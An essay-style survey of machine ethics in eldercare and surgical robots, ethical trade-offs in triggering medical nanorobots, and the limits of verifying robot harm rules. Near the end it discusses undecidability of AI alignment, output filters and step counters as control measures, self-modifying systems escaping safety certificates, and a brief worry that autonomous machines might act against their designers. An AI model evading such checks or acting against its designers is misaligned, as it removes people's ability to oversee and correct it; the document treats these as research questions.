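In a chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015), the Andersons imagine a more capable robot called EthEl working in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking tells EthEl that he will take his medicine later. The robot accepts this because only a small benefit is at stake. By the second reminder, he will soon be in a lot of pain if he doesn't take it. When he ignores the robot, it explains the problem and then fetches a nurse. The same rule governs when the robot charges its battery, because a robot with a flat battery cannot reach a patient who needs it.

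The group later built something close to this. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) presents software that turns a robot's perceptions into a table of possible actions, scores each action on seven duties, and picks the ethically preferable one. The robot can charge itself, remind a patient, engage with a patient, give a warning, notify an overseer or look for a task. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), they report running the method on a simulated robot and a real one.

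These demonstrations show that a machine can choose its everyday actions this way, but not that its choices are good. To test rules learned by the same general method, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The ethicists gave the same answer as the software 123 times out of 140. Agreement was fairly high, though the questions described simplified cases and no resident's health depended on the answers.

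### What the scores leave to people

The learned rule is simple to apply, but most of the difficult judgement goes into the scores that somebody must first supply. Suppose Walter refuses the antibiotic because his cousin once had a bad reaction to it. If a nurse considers this reasonable caution, she scores accepting his refusal +2 on autonomy, and under the rule she should accept it. If she considers it an irrational fear, the score is +1 and she should try again. That one-point difference changes the answer in seven of the nine possible combinations of harm and benefit scores.

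Users of MedEthEx answer questions written with an ethicist's advice, and the program converts their answers into scores, so two nurses who agree about the facts should get the same recommendation. However, the person who wrote the questions decides what counts as an irrational fear.

In the same collection, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier, Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock discuss the wider worry that moral values can't be expressed as numbers. They imagine a man who arrives 15 minutes late for a friend's wedding and misunderstands friendship so badly that he offers the friend $15 to make up for it. But they point out that every method of programming ethics faces this problem, and that putting numbers on values may be no worse than a doctor asking a patient to rate pain from 1 to 10. The comparison works better for harm than for autonomy, because patients are the best judges of their own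 pain, while somebody else scores how far a patient's decision counts as his own.

Lucas and Comstock also argue that a form of utilitarianism would give the same verdict in the healthcare case as the duties the Andersons used. If so, the program's success does not show that Ross's theory is right, although a hospital might not mind which theory a working rule was based on.

Another objection is that four cases are very few, and none involved a patient who risked some harm without also losing some benefit. The program filled this gap by leaving its conditions as loose as the examples allowed. Anderson and colleagues call this "somewhat speculative" and would tighten the rule if a counterexample turned up. This is tolerable with 18 combinations, which an ethicist can check in an afternoon, but nobody could check every combination of the later robot's seven duties and six actions by hand.

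The Andersons' more recent program, GenEth, deals with part of this problem by collecting an ethicist's judgements on one case after another. If the ethicist gives opposite answers for two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction. Either the existing duties do not capture some difference between the cases, or the scale is too coarse. For example, an ethicist might say that the robot should notify the nurse about one missed dose but not about another with the same scores. The program would then prompt the ethicist for the difference, and could add a duty or extra levels of harm.

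Hutler and colleagues support teaching robots by example, but worry that examples written for human carers will teach robots the wrong lesson. A nurse may be right to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and an adviser program could reasonably tell her to. That doesn't mean a robot should judge whether Walter's decision is his own, or argue with him about it. The Andersons' reminder robot partly avoids this problem because it doesn't assess his reasons, but it therefore has to report refusals that a nurse would simply have respected.

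The Andersons generally hold that machines should make decisions only where experts agree. The program can learn only from agreed cases, an adviser can pass a hard case to its user, and if ethicists disagree about a whole area, machines should not make decisions there. This sensible limit would rule out copying experts' answers about acceptable civilian deaths, because those answers vary enormously. There is probably more agreement about medicine reminders. But for the original cases, Anderson and colleagues relied on a book by two bioethicists and on their own ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus, and did not survey the profession.

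A robot on duty also cannot avoid deciding, even if ethicists disagree about Walter's case, because doing nothing in effect accepts his refusal. Calling a nurse is the obvious fallback, but Walter may have asked for privacy, or the only nurse on the night shift may be dealing with an emergency.

### How people judge the robot's answer

The psychologist Matti Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether people want human and robot nurses to respond differently when a patient refuses medication. They ran a small field study and a series of experiments, with more than 2,000 participants in all. Participants read about a human or robot nurse who was instructed to medicate an unwilling patient by force, and who either obeyed or respected the refusal. According to Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, participants found respecting the refusal equally acceptable from a human and a robot,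 but forcing the medicine significantly less acceptable from a robot. Participants also held the human more responsible for either decision and rated humans as more trustworthy.

Soares and colleagues ran a milder version of the experiment with 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. In their story, set in 2035, a home-care patient with no cognitive problems refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot, explains what the patient would gain by taking it or lose by not taking it. Lena then either respects the decision or tells the patient, without using force, that she will have to take it. Participants rated Lena from 1 to 7.

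| Average rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Respecting the refusal was more acceptable, and this time it made no reliable difference whether Lena was a robot. The two sets of experiments are compatible if people object to a robot physically forcing a patient but not especially to a robot that insists. The researchers also recruited participants differently and changed some questions, which may explain the difference instead.

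As in the missile experiments, people held the machine to much the same standard as the human but judged it differently in other ways. They rated the human's moral responsibility at 4.44 and the robot's at 3.30. In a nursing home, a family that does not blame the robot for ignoring a patient's refusal may not know whom to blame.

The results give a designer only limited guidance. Insisting still scored above the midpoint of the acceptability scale. It also made Lena seem more competent, but more trustworthy only when Lena talked about the benefits of the medicine. People who imagined a more human-looking robot also found its behaviour more acceptable. The correlation was weak, but it suggests that a manufacturer could win some approval by making the robot look more human without changing the rule it follows.

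The sample is a further limitation. Soares and colleagues recruited through social networks and acquaintances, two-thirds of the participants were women, and most had a university education. Only 11.5% said they had ever needed healthcare assistance. The sample therefore included few of the people most likely to be cared for by a robot, and they might feel differently about one that doesn't accept a patient's refusal.

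### What a clinician may hand over

Under Hutler and colleagues' Partnership Principle, a nurse may give a robot a task only if she reasonably believes the robot will not violate her own obligations. The robot meets this standard if its actions would have been acceptable had she done them herself.

Hutler and colleagues give two reasons for the principle. The moral reason is that people should not escape responsibility by handing morally questionable tasks to someone, or something, that follows laxer rules. The practical reason is that partners with different rules interfere with each other's work. They illustrate this with Kant's story of a murderer who comes to the door looking for the owner of the house. A servant lies and says the owner is out, but the owner has meanwhile slipped out the back door, and the murderer catches him there. In the nursing home, a nurse might promise Walter that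 nobody will bother him about the antibiotic again, and then the robot might return an hour later with another reminder.

Nurses' professional codes require them to respect a competent patient's refusal, to explain its consequences and to consider whether illness has impaired the patient's judgement. A nurse could therefore let the robot deliver the antibiotic and remind Walter about it, but she would have to assess his judgement herself. She would also need a way to record that she has accepted his refusal, so that the robot stops asking. What makes her belief about the robot reasonable is less clear. She cannot inspect its software during a shift, so she would depend on the hospital and the manufacturer.

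Surgery is harder, because a patient under anaesthetic cannot repeat a refusal. Suppose Walter agrees to an operation but refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds. A surgical robot might choose a faster technique that usually causes more bleeding, because most patients can have a transfusion. That choice could be fatal for Walter. Under the Partnership Principle, the surgeon may let the robot choose the technique only if there is good reason to believe that it will take Walter's refusal into account. The robot must also return control to the surgeon if it finds something that Walter never agreed to have removed.

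Most surgical robots in hospitals do not yet make such choices. Audrey Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 that 86% of the 49 surgical robots cleared by American regulators between 2015 and 2023 only assisted a surgeon, who kept continuous control. Some orthopaedic robots cut bone by themselves, but they follow a plan the surgeon has approved.

Laboratory robots have gone further. In 2022, a robot from Johns Hopkins University stitched together the cut ends of the intestine in living pigs, largely by itself. In July 2025, a Johns Hopkins team reported that another robot, trained on videos of surgeons, had completed the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal on all eight organs tested, which were taken from dead pigs. It corrected its own mistakes and needed no human help.

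By 2026, robots had carried out substantial parts of an operation alone, but the most autonomous soft-tissue work was still on animals and animal organs. Eight successes are also weak evidence for a surgeon who needs a reasonable belief about safety. A robot that failed on one gallbladder in ten would still have a 43% chance of completing eight in a row. The experiment used organs on a laboratory bench, with no patient who could bleed to death or who had refused a transfusion, so it could not test whether the robot would respect Walter's choice.

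## Medical nanorobots and harm inside one body

A surgeon can take over from a surgical robot during an operation, but nobody could take over from a dose of DNA nanorobots, because one syringe holds billions of them and each reacts separately to the molecules it touches. Their designer therefore has to decide beforehand which cells they will harm.

### What exists in 2026

Researchers have tested medical nanorobots and microrobots in laboratories and animals, but hospitals do not yet treat people with them. *Nanorobotic Approaches Against Multidrug-Resistant Infections* (Sayad, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the devices it reviewed had reached clinical trials or human use. Doctors do use magnets to steer swallowable cameras around the stomach, but those cameras are the size of a large pill.

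The robot closest to a human trial is probably a drug capsule from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The University of Würzburg, a partner in the project, says clinical trials are the next goal. Fox News' *Grain-sized robot could change how doctors deliver drugs* reports that the team thinks trials may be possible within three to five years.

Much more ambitious machines have been proposed, but nobody has built them. The nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas (2003), in *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA*, estimated that an artificial red blood cell would need an onboard computer capable of only about 1,000 operations a second, and that an artificial white cell that eats germs would need about a million. The philosopher Rafael Capurro, in *Reflections on Ethical Aspects of Nanomedicine*, quotes Freitas's plan for curing a viral brain infection. A doctor would inject a tenth of a millilitre of fluid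 containing 10 billion devices, which would destroy every virus particle and repair the damaged cells within an hour.

### DNA devices that open on contact

Engineers can fold long strands of DNA into chosen shapes, a technique called *DNA origami*. They can also make *aptamers*, short strands that bind to one particular molecule. They can combine the two to build a container with a molecular lock.

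The best-known example is a DNA tube that encloses thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot. The aptamers that hold the tube shut bind to nucleolin, a protein on the cells lining a tumour's blood vessels. When they do, the tube opens and the exposed thrombin starts a clot, which cuts off the tumour's blood supply. *Nano bio-robots* (Anto, Mukherjee and Mukherjee, 2025) describes safety and efficacy results from mice and miniature pigs. The pigs had no tumours, so their results are evidence only about safety.

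Anto and colleagues write that nucleolin appears only on the cells lining a tumour's vessels. This can be true only of the cell surface, because ordinary cells contain plenty of nucleolin. A wound that spilled the contents of healthy cells might therefore trigger the nanorobots by mistake, and a clot in the wrong artery could cause a stroke.

Sayad and colleagues describe a DNA cage containing lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cell walls. The cage opens in response to the chemical signals that bacteria release when they are crowded together. It destroyed 80 to 90% of the *biofilms* formed by two drug-resistant species. Biofilms are slimy layers that protect bacteria from antibiotics. Harmless bacteria also use such signals, so the designer has to find one that the helpful species in a patient's gut don't share.

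Some devices have no trigger. One type, designed for bladder cancer, propels itself with an enzyme that breaks down the urea in urine. Versions loaded with radioactive iodine shrank bladder tumours in mice by 90%, according to Anto and colleagues. The iodine gives off radiation constantly, so which cells it damages depends on where the devices collect.

### Capsules and screws steered by magnets

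A person outside the body keeps some control over magnetic devices. *Clinically Ready Magnetic Microrobots for Targeted Therapies* (Landers, Hertle and colleagues, 2025) describes an ETH Zurich capsule, a gelatin ball 1.69 mm wide, which is large for a microrobot. It contains iron oxide that responds to magnets, tantalum that shows up on X-rays, and a drug. After a catheter releases the capsule into a blood vessel, the surgeon uses a handheld controller to steer it with electromagnets around the patient's head, watching it on an X-ray screen. A rapidly alternating magnetic field then heats the iron oxide, which dissolves the gelatin within 40 seconds and releases the drug.

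In a laboratory model of a forked vessel, with fluid flowing at up to 84 cm a second, the capsule took the intended branch in more than 95% of tests. Landers and colleagues report this success rate only for the laboratory fork, although Robotics and Automation News (2025) links it to the animal tests. In a silicone copy of a patient's arteries, a capsule carrying a clot-dissolving drug broke up or flushed away most of a human blood clot within 19 minutes.

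The animal tests were more modest. In pigs, the team tracked capsules by X-ray as they passed through the arteries of the head in a little over a second. In sheep, the team steered two capsules through the fluid around the brain and into one of the brain's inner chambers. These experiments are evidence that doctors could see and move the capsules in a large animal, but the experiments did not test whether the capsules cured anything.

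Another ETH Zurich group, led by Simone Schürle, uses swarms of much smaller particles. A rotating magnetic field makes them tumble, and the tiny whirlpools they create push a clot-dissolving drug towards the blockage. UA.News' *Microrobots improved blood flow recovery in pig experiments*, relaying a Live Science report, says that in a silicone vessel the drug dissolved clots about ten times faster with the particles than without them. In live pigs with clots in their kidney vessels, the combination restored blood flow over a larger area than the drug alone. The group had not yet published the results in a peer-reviewed paper and did not track how the pigs fared afterwards.

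Steering can also fail. IO+'s *World-first* (2026) describes a screw-shaped robot from the University of Twente that drills through brain tissue as an outside magnet spins it. If the magnet spins too fast, the robot stalls, slips or moves erratically. In laboratory tests on sheep brain tissue, this happened above about 1.8 rotations a second. When the researchers pumped blood through the vessels, as in a living brain, the limit fell below 0.45. A surgeon who relied on tests without blood flow could therefore lose control of the robot at a speed that had seemed safe.

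### Robots with a program inside

The newest devices carry a computer. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (December 2025) announced swimming robots of about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, smaller than a grain of salt. They sense their surroundings, respond without outside control, run for months and cost about a penny each. Penn Today adds that they are powered by light, sense local temperature and can follow complex programmed paths.

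A programmer could give such a robot a conditional rule, such as "move towards warmth", and change it later, which nobody can do with a folded DNA tube after injection. But The University Network's *World's Smallest Programmable Robots Could Transform Medicine* notes that the robots swim only in carefully prepared laboratory environments. They run on light, which scatters in tissue, so they would be difficult to power deep inside a patient. They are a step towards the machines Freitas imagined, but not yet a medical treatment.

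### Choosing the trigger

The designer of a DNA device makes most of the moral choice by selecting the molecule that opens it. In a hypothetical cancer treatment, the devices meet 100 billion healthy cells and 1 billion tumour cells, and kill any cell that opens them. If they respond to a marker present on 90% of tumour cells and on 1 healthy cell in 1,000, they would kill 900 million tumour cells and 100 million healthy ones.

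Even at an error rate of one in 1,000, the device kills 100 million healthy cells. It also misses 100 million tumour cells that lack the marker. The designer could add a second marker with the same error rates and require both before the device opens. If the markers are independent, one healthy cell in a million has both, so 100,000 die, but 190 million tumour cells survive because only 81% have both.

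| What opens the device | Healthy cells killed | Tumour cells missed |
|---|---|---|
| The first marker | 100 million | 100 million |
| Both markers, if they are independent | 100,000 | 190 million |
| Both markers, if 10% of healthy cells with the first also have the second | 10 million | 190 million |
| Either marker, if they are independent | About 200 million | 10 million |

In 2012, Shawn Douglas, Ido Bachelet and George Church built a lock of this kind, a DNA barrel that opened only when two aptamers had both bound their target markers. Requiring both markers spares more healthy cells, while accepting either one kills more of the tumour. No setting does both, and the device has no information about which matters more to the patient.

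The third row of the table shows the risk of assuming that markers are independent. Many tumour markers are proteins that cells make when they grow quickly, and healthy cells in the gut lining and bone marrow grow quickly too. A healthy cell with one such marker is therefore more likely to have another. If 10% of the healthy cells with the first marker also have the second, the lock kills 10 million of them, a hundred times as many as a designer who assumed independence would expect. Measuring each marker separately would not reveal this, so the designer has to look for both on the same cells, in samples from every organ the devices might reach.

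### Dead cells and harm to a person

A designer who minimised only the number of dead healthy cells could still choose the wrong trigger. Ron Sender and Ron Milo estimated in 2021 that an adult's body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, or 100 million in about half a minute. If the false triggers were spread across the blood and the gut lining, the patient might not notice them.

But the heart's natural pacemaker depends on only about 10,000 specialised cells. A trigger that killed 100,000 cells could be fatal if they included the pacemaker cells, so the stricter lock in the example could do more harm than the looser one. The harm depends on which cells die, what they were doing and whether the body can replace them. With the thrombin device, the number of dead cells is also a poor measure of harm, because one clot in a brain artery can disable a patient.

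The number of surviving tumour cells affects how soon the patient's tumour grows back. To reach a billion cells again, 100 million survivors would have to double about 3.3 times, and 190 million about 2.4 times. Without further treatment, the tumour would therefore return about one doubling time sooner with the stricter lock, which might mean weeks in a fast cancer and many months in a slow one. A second dose would also work less well, because most of the survivors would be cells without the right markers.

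Whether the treatment harmed the patient also depends on the default it is compared with. If she lives five years longer with damaged hearing, she is better off than with no treatment, but worse off than with a standard drug that would have given her the same five years without the damage. A count of cells cannot distinguish between these cases.

### The comparison with weapons

Lethal robots and medical nanorobots both have to tell targets from non-targets using indirect signs, such as the shape of a rifle or a protein on a cell. The medical question is simpler because it has no equivalent of surrender, which immediately stops a soldier from being a lawful target. However, a fixed sign can fail in both settings, because soldiers can hide their rifles, and tumour cells without the protein can survive treatment and multiply.

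A weapon that wrongly attacked one civilian in every 1,000 it encountered might kill a few people in a village, while the same error rate killed 100 million cells in the example. But a laboratory can measure a device's error rate on millions of healthy cells before treating anyone, whereas an army cannot ethically run such a test on civilians.

The biggest moral difference between medical and lethal robots concerns collateral damage. Healthy cells have no rights or interests, so a designer may weigh their total loss against the benefit to the patient. John Taurek objected to adding up deaths because nobody suffers the total. His objection does not apply here because the patient bears the whole loss. A surgeon may remove a kidney to save the patient's life, but a commander who applied the same reasoning to a village would be treating its people as parts of one body.

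Weapons and medical nanorobots can both be hard to recall after release. A drone's operator can order it home until it fires, but nobody can recall a buried landmine or a dose of DNA devices. Some microrobots are easier to remove. The Twente screw can back out along its own track at 2.9 mm a second, and doctors could guide some magnetic particles to a catheter that collects them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have also built metal microrobots that break down after a preset time, from minutes to months, and tested them in mice, according to ICT&health's *Metalen microrobots openen nieuwe deur in zorg*.

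Landers and colleagues present dissolving the ETH Zurich capsule as a safety measure if it goes to the wrong place, but dissolving it is also how they release the drug. If the capsule carried a clot-dissolving drug, this emergency stop would release the drug in the wrong part of the patient's body. That may be safer than leaving the capsule to block an artery, but the drug could still harm the patient.

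Researchers have often neglected the problem of removing devices after use. *Frontiers of Medical Micro/Nanorobotics* (Soto and Chrostowski, 2018) surveyed animal studies and found only three articles on devices powered by magnets, ultrasound or light that offered a way to retrieve them. In *Deployment and clearance of microrobots for localized therapy*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that the field still has no agreed standard for how much material may safely stay in the body. They doubt that one percentage could work for every part of the body, because a trace left in the brain's blood vessels may be worse than a larger amount passing through the gut. They also warn that a device that breaks down may still be unsafe because its fragments may be toxic.

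Whether a person can intervene depends on how fast the device works. In the silicone arteries, the ETH Zurich capsule reached its intended branches in 53 to 100 milliseconds. People usually need about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so the operator has to set the magnetic field before the capsule reaches the fork. The Twente screw moves through brain tissue at 0.2 mm a second, taking nearly a minute to travel a centimetre, so a surgeon has time to stop it. A person has no time to approve the opening of a DNA lock, and couldn't check each of a billion cells anyway.

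### Consent when nobody can withdraw

An imperfect trigger in a medical nanorobot is much easier to justify than an imperfect weapon, because the patient can usually consent and stands to benefit. A person with an otherwise fatal cancer might reasonably accept a 5% risk of death from false triggers in return for a good chance of a cure.

Consent to nanorobots is harder than consent to many drugs. A patient can stop taking a tablet, but she cannot withdraw from treatment by devices already in her blood unless they can be disabled. She also needs to know which trigger was chosen and which organs false triggers are likely to affect. In a first human trial, the doctors would not be sure which organs these are, because the relevant proteins may be on different cells in a mouse or a pig than in a human.

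The leading use for the magnetic devices is treating stroke, but many stroke patients cannot speak or understand an explanation, and treatment cannot wait until they recover. Doctors already give emergency treatment without consent when they judge it to be in the patient's interests. That practice could cover a proven microrobot, but it fits an experimental one less well, because doctors would be using it partly to learn something for future patients.

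Capurro expects nanoscale tests to find diseases that doctors cannot yet treat, which would make informed consent and the patient's right not to know harder to uphold. He also asks how very fast diagnosis might affect a patient's moral decisions. If a device could find and treat a disease in one visit, the patient might have only a few minutes to decide whether to accept treatment. Permission for a test should not automatically count as permission for whatever treatment the same device can deliver.

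### When the harm leaves the body

Medical nanorobots are more like weapons when they put people other than the patient at risk. This can happen through *shedding*, the escape of devices in blood, urine or faeces. Freitas recommends control protocols for devices that leave the body through bleeding. A simple one would be to make them inactive outside the bloodstream. Hospitals already take precautions with patients who have received radioactive iodine, because their urine can expose others to radiation, and the bladder-cancer devices would need similar precautions. Pregnancy raises a more serious question, because the devices might reach the fetus, which would bear some of the risk and might gain nothing from the treatment.

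Treating an infection can also affect people other than the patient. The lysozyme cage left between 10 and 20% of the biofilm intact. If the surviving bacteria lacked the signal that opens the cage, they could multiply and spread to others. Sayad and colleagues expect that combining physical and chemical attack will reduce the risk of resistance, because the combination kills more bacteria with less antibiotic. This is plausible, but it needs testing over many generations of bacteria.

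Capurro worries about terrorists using nanomachines, and about new forms of surveillance that would threaten privacy and autonomy. With existing technology, the more realistic danger is that someone could change a medical nanorobot's trigger from a tumour marker to a protein found on healthy heart cells, which could turn the same container into a poison. The attacker would still have to make a large dose and get it into the victim's blood, and ordinary poisons are much easier to obtain.

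The most famous fear about medical nanorobots is self-replication. Freitas's firm rule is that mechanical ones should not copy themselves inside the body. He argues that they do not need to, because a factory can make as many as the patient requires and a doctor can inject them. Leaving out the copying machinery also makes each device smaller, simpler and better suited to its task. He doubts that regulators would ever approve a non-biological device that could replicate, evolve or mutate in a patient.

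The rule is sensible, but it leaves an important gap because it covers only mechanical devices. Some researchers use living bacteria as medical robots, and bacteria replicate. Soto and Chrostowski describe engineered *Salmonella* that make a toxin inside a mouse's tumour and then burst to release it. A few survive and multiply, so the cycle repeats, and replication is therefore part of the treatment. Soto and Chrostowski warn that such devices could spread in unwanted ways, and an escaped strain might infect other people. Banning all living devices would rule out some promising treatments, but these devices need a reliable limit on their replication, such as dependence on a nutrient that only the doctor supplies.

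People can also go without a treatment because it is scarce. Capurro calls this the "nano divide" and expects it both within health systems and between rich and poor countries, unless the new treatments turn out better and cheaper than existing ones. Even a robot that costs a penny could be expensive to use, because it may need other equipment and staff. The ETH Zurich capsule, for example, needs large electromagnets, X-ray equipment and trained staff. A hospital with one such system and two stroke patients would have to choose between them, and their consent to treatment would not determine who should receive it.

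### A thin literature and ethics by design

Little has been written on the ethics of medical nanorobots, and little of that deals with particular devices. Sayad and colleagues list the lack of ethical frameworks among the obstacles to using nanorobots in medicine. Capurro's essay is mostly a commentary on Freitas's predictions, so it discusses possible futures more than how many healthy cells a trigger may kill. The engineering reviews cover toxicity and retrieval in much more detail, but they seldom discuss who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

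Capurro's main practical advice is precaution. When nobody knows how toxic a material is, he thinks researchers should act to prevent harm before they have proof of it, especially if the material goes inside the body. He is particularly wary of changing the brain for purposes other than healing. Precaution is a good reason to test slowly, but it doesn't determine when to stop testing. For a patient who will die within months, waiting for another two years of animal studies may do more harm than trying an uncertain treatment.

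He also considers autonomous nanomachines undesirable, because damage to an onboard computer could make them impossible to steer and they might eventually act against their designers. The second danger is science fiction, as he says of its most extreme version. The first is closer to real problems, such as the Twente screw losing step with its magnet. His objection to autonomy does not fit a DNA device well, because the device has no computer and nobody steers it. It can still do harm by working as intended on a cell its maker overlooked.

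*Ethics by design* means writing moral requirements into a product's first specification, so that reviewers do not have to look for problems in a finished device. In 2021, the European Commission published guidance on using this approach in artificial intelligence projects. Little work applies it to medical nanorobots, but engineers have proposed some of the necessary parts. Wang and colleagues want designers to plan a device's removal together with its medical function, and researchers to report how much material remains, where it is and how quickly it disappears. They also expect safety limits, understandable software and supervision by clinicians to matter more as microrobots become more autonomous.

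These proposals mostly concern whether the device is safe, and leave out who chooses the trigger. Before setting the trigger, a designer could ask patients which losses of healthy cells they would accept for a better chance of destroying the tumour. A manufacturer might then give patients some say in that trade-off by offering two versions, one that opens on a single marker and one that requires both. A young parent with an aggressive cancer might choose the first, and an 85-year-old with a slow-growing one might prefer the second.

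## Checking that a robot will follow its harm rule

A patient who accepts a nanorobot, or a nurse who leaves a care robot alone with a resident, has to trust that the device will do what its maker claims. Suppose a care robot has the rule "never leave a hot drink within a child's reach". Somebody could still get scalded in at least three ways. A programming error might make the robot skip the rule when its battery is low. The program might follow the rule but leave hot tea beside a confused resident, whom the rule does not mention. Or the robot's camera system might misidentify a child on the floor as a large doll.

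Each failure needs a different check. In engineering, *verification* means checking that a program follows its specification, and *validation* means checking that the specification is the right one. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) applies this distinction to machine ethics. A robot that passes both checks can still do harm if its sensors or estimates are wrong, and engineers can find these errors only by testing the robot and watching it in use.

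### What no program can check

The *halting problem* is to work out, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no program can do this correctly in every case.

The proof supposes that such a checker exists and uses it to build a second program, the troublemaker. The troublemaker takes in the text of a program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. The troublemaker then runs for ever if the checker predicts that the program would finish, and stops otherwise. When the troublemaker is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no such checker can exist. Running a program and waiting would not settle the question either, because a program that is still going after a year might stop a minute later.

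*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) applies this result to robots through four versions of the trolley problem. The first is the usual dilemma, in which a bystander must choose between children on one track and workmen on the other. In the second, a known villain stands at the switch, and the bystander could shoot her but does not know that she is about to change her mind. In the third, she pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move, so shooting her would achieve nothing. A person would do no better than a robot in these three cases.

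The fourth case is different. The villain, who has apparently reformed, builds an automatic control for the switch and hands over its complete source code. A robot guard must release her if the software will never send a train onto a closed track where people are working, and must detain her if it ever would. There is a right answer, and the code determines it, but Englert and colleagues prove that no guard program can always find it. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

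1. Take any program and input, and suppose that nobody knows whether the program will finish.
2. Write switch software that runs this program and, if it finishes, sends the next train onto the closed track.
3. The switch software is dangerous if the program finishes, and harmless if it does not.
4. A guard that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

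Accepting only software that always responds promptly does not solve the problem. In another version, the engineer promises that the running time will grow only in proportion to the length of the incoming signal. The software runs the mystery program for as many steps as the signal has symbols, then stops. If the program finishes within those steps, the software sends the train onto the closed track. The software always stays within this limit, but if the mystery program would eventually finish, some sufficiently long signal will cause a disaster. The guard cannot rule this out by testing signals one at a time, because there are infinitely many.

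Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and caused whole convoys to crash. An army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their programs and use deadly force only if the software is malicious. Whatever program the drones run, there will be some vehicle that they misjudge or never reach a decision about.

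The proof assumes that the guard or drone is a digital computer that must be right about every program anyone could write, for signals of any length. It also assumes that the guard must either release the engineer or detain her, and cannot fit a mechanical lock to the switch. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. They admit that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial, and add that "most programs" is hard to define when there are infinitely many.

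They nevertheless think their results make a strong case for banning autonomous weapons. The theorem seems a weak reason for a ban, since it applies equally to the software in lifts and infusion pumps. They warn more persuasively that a government whose weapon had killed unlawfully might excuse the error as "provably unavoidable". That would misuse the theorem, which rules out a test that works for all programs but does not show that any particular killing was unavoidable.

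In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) gives another military example, in which a drone has locked on to an airbase when civilians gather there, apparently as human shields. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the drone's learned moral program will reach a new decision, so the drone might carry out the strike because the program is still calculating. An engineer could prevent this by making the drone turn away unless the program approves the strike again within two seconds. Passamonti's main concern is whether machines can be moral agents, and the timer would not make the drone one.

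### Programs simple enough to check

The timer is a small example of the general reply to these arguments, which is to build machines that always finish. Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), though they accept that no test works on every program. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. If the inputs also have a fixed size, a tester could in principle try them all.

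In practice, a robot has far too many possible inputs to check them all. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that checks each output as the machine produces it and replaces any unacceptable output with a safe one. Arkin's ethical governor has much the same structure. The filter guarantees acceptable outputs only if its standard is right and a safe substitute always exists, and there may be none when a robot is holding a patient above a bath.

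The guarantee can also disappear when a programmer puts the network in a loop, so that each output leads to another input, as in a robot that keeps acting. Melo and colleagues propose restoring it with a counter that stops the machine after a set number of steps. But a filter that judges one output at a time may still miss harm that builds up over several, for example if a robot lowered a patient's heating twenty times, by one harmless degree each time.

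In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a certificate for a fixed machine may no longer hold after its software changes. He argues that no algorithm can always determine beforehand whether a safe program will still be safe after it modifies itself. This is a serious problem for a machine that rewrites itself without limit. A hospital can largely avoid it by not allowing a care robot to change its own program and by checking each update before installing it.

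Englert and colleagues recommend another way around the theorem. The maker would have to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking its steps is routine. If the villain in the story had to provide a proof, the guard would never release her with dangerous software, although it would also detain an honest engineer who could not find a proof. For a weapon or an infusion pump, rejecting safe software seems better than accepting dangerous software.

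### Proofs about a rescue robot

The usual way to verify an ethical robot is *model checking*, which searches every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, for one that breaks a stated rule. Ordinary testing covers only some of the runs.

Dennis and colleagues model-checked their rebuilt version of the software from Winfield's rescue trials. The checker needed a finite world, so they used a five-by-five grid. The robot could move to any square in one turn, and each of two people had a 50% chance of stepping towards a hole.

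The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its destination. It could not confirm that nobody fell into the hole, because person 2 fell in about 72% of the time. Dennis and colleagues did prove that a person never fell in if the robot detected that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

They then checked the decision software without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with some combination of four predicted outcomes: the person falls, the person collides, the robot falls, or the robot collides. The checker covered all 65,536 cases. The software chose an action predicted to drop the person into the hole only when every other action was predicted to do the same.

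This second proof holds for any room layout, but it covers only predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge, the software can follow its rule and still let her fall. Dennis and colleagues also note that the software looks only one action ahead, so a harmless action could leave it with only harmful ones to choose from next.

Dennis and Fisher describe a similar check on an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. Its rules ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, the aircraft and property. The checker tried every combination of four landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would choose an empty public road only when no empty field was available. The result holds only if someone has correctly told the aircraft which fields are empty.

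A model checker could confirm that a weapon's software never permits an attack once it has classed the target as a hospital. Proportionality is much harder to check because the checker needs an exact rule. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) says that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack was proportionate. It would be possible to prove that a weapon obeys a casualty limit, but the proof would not show whether the limit was lawful.

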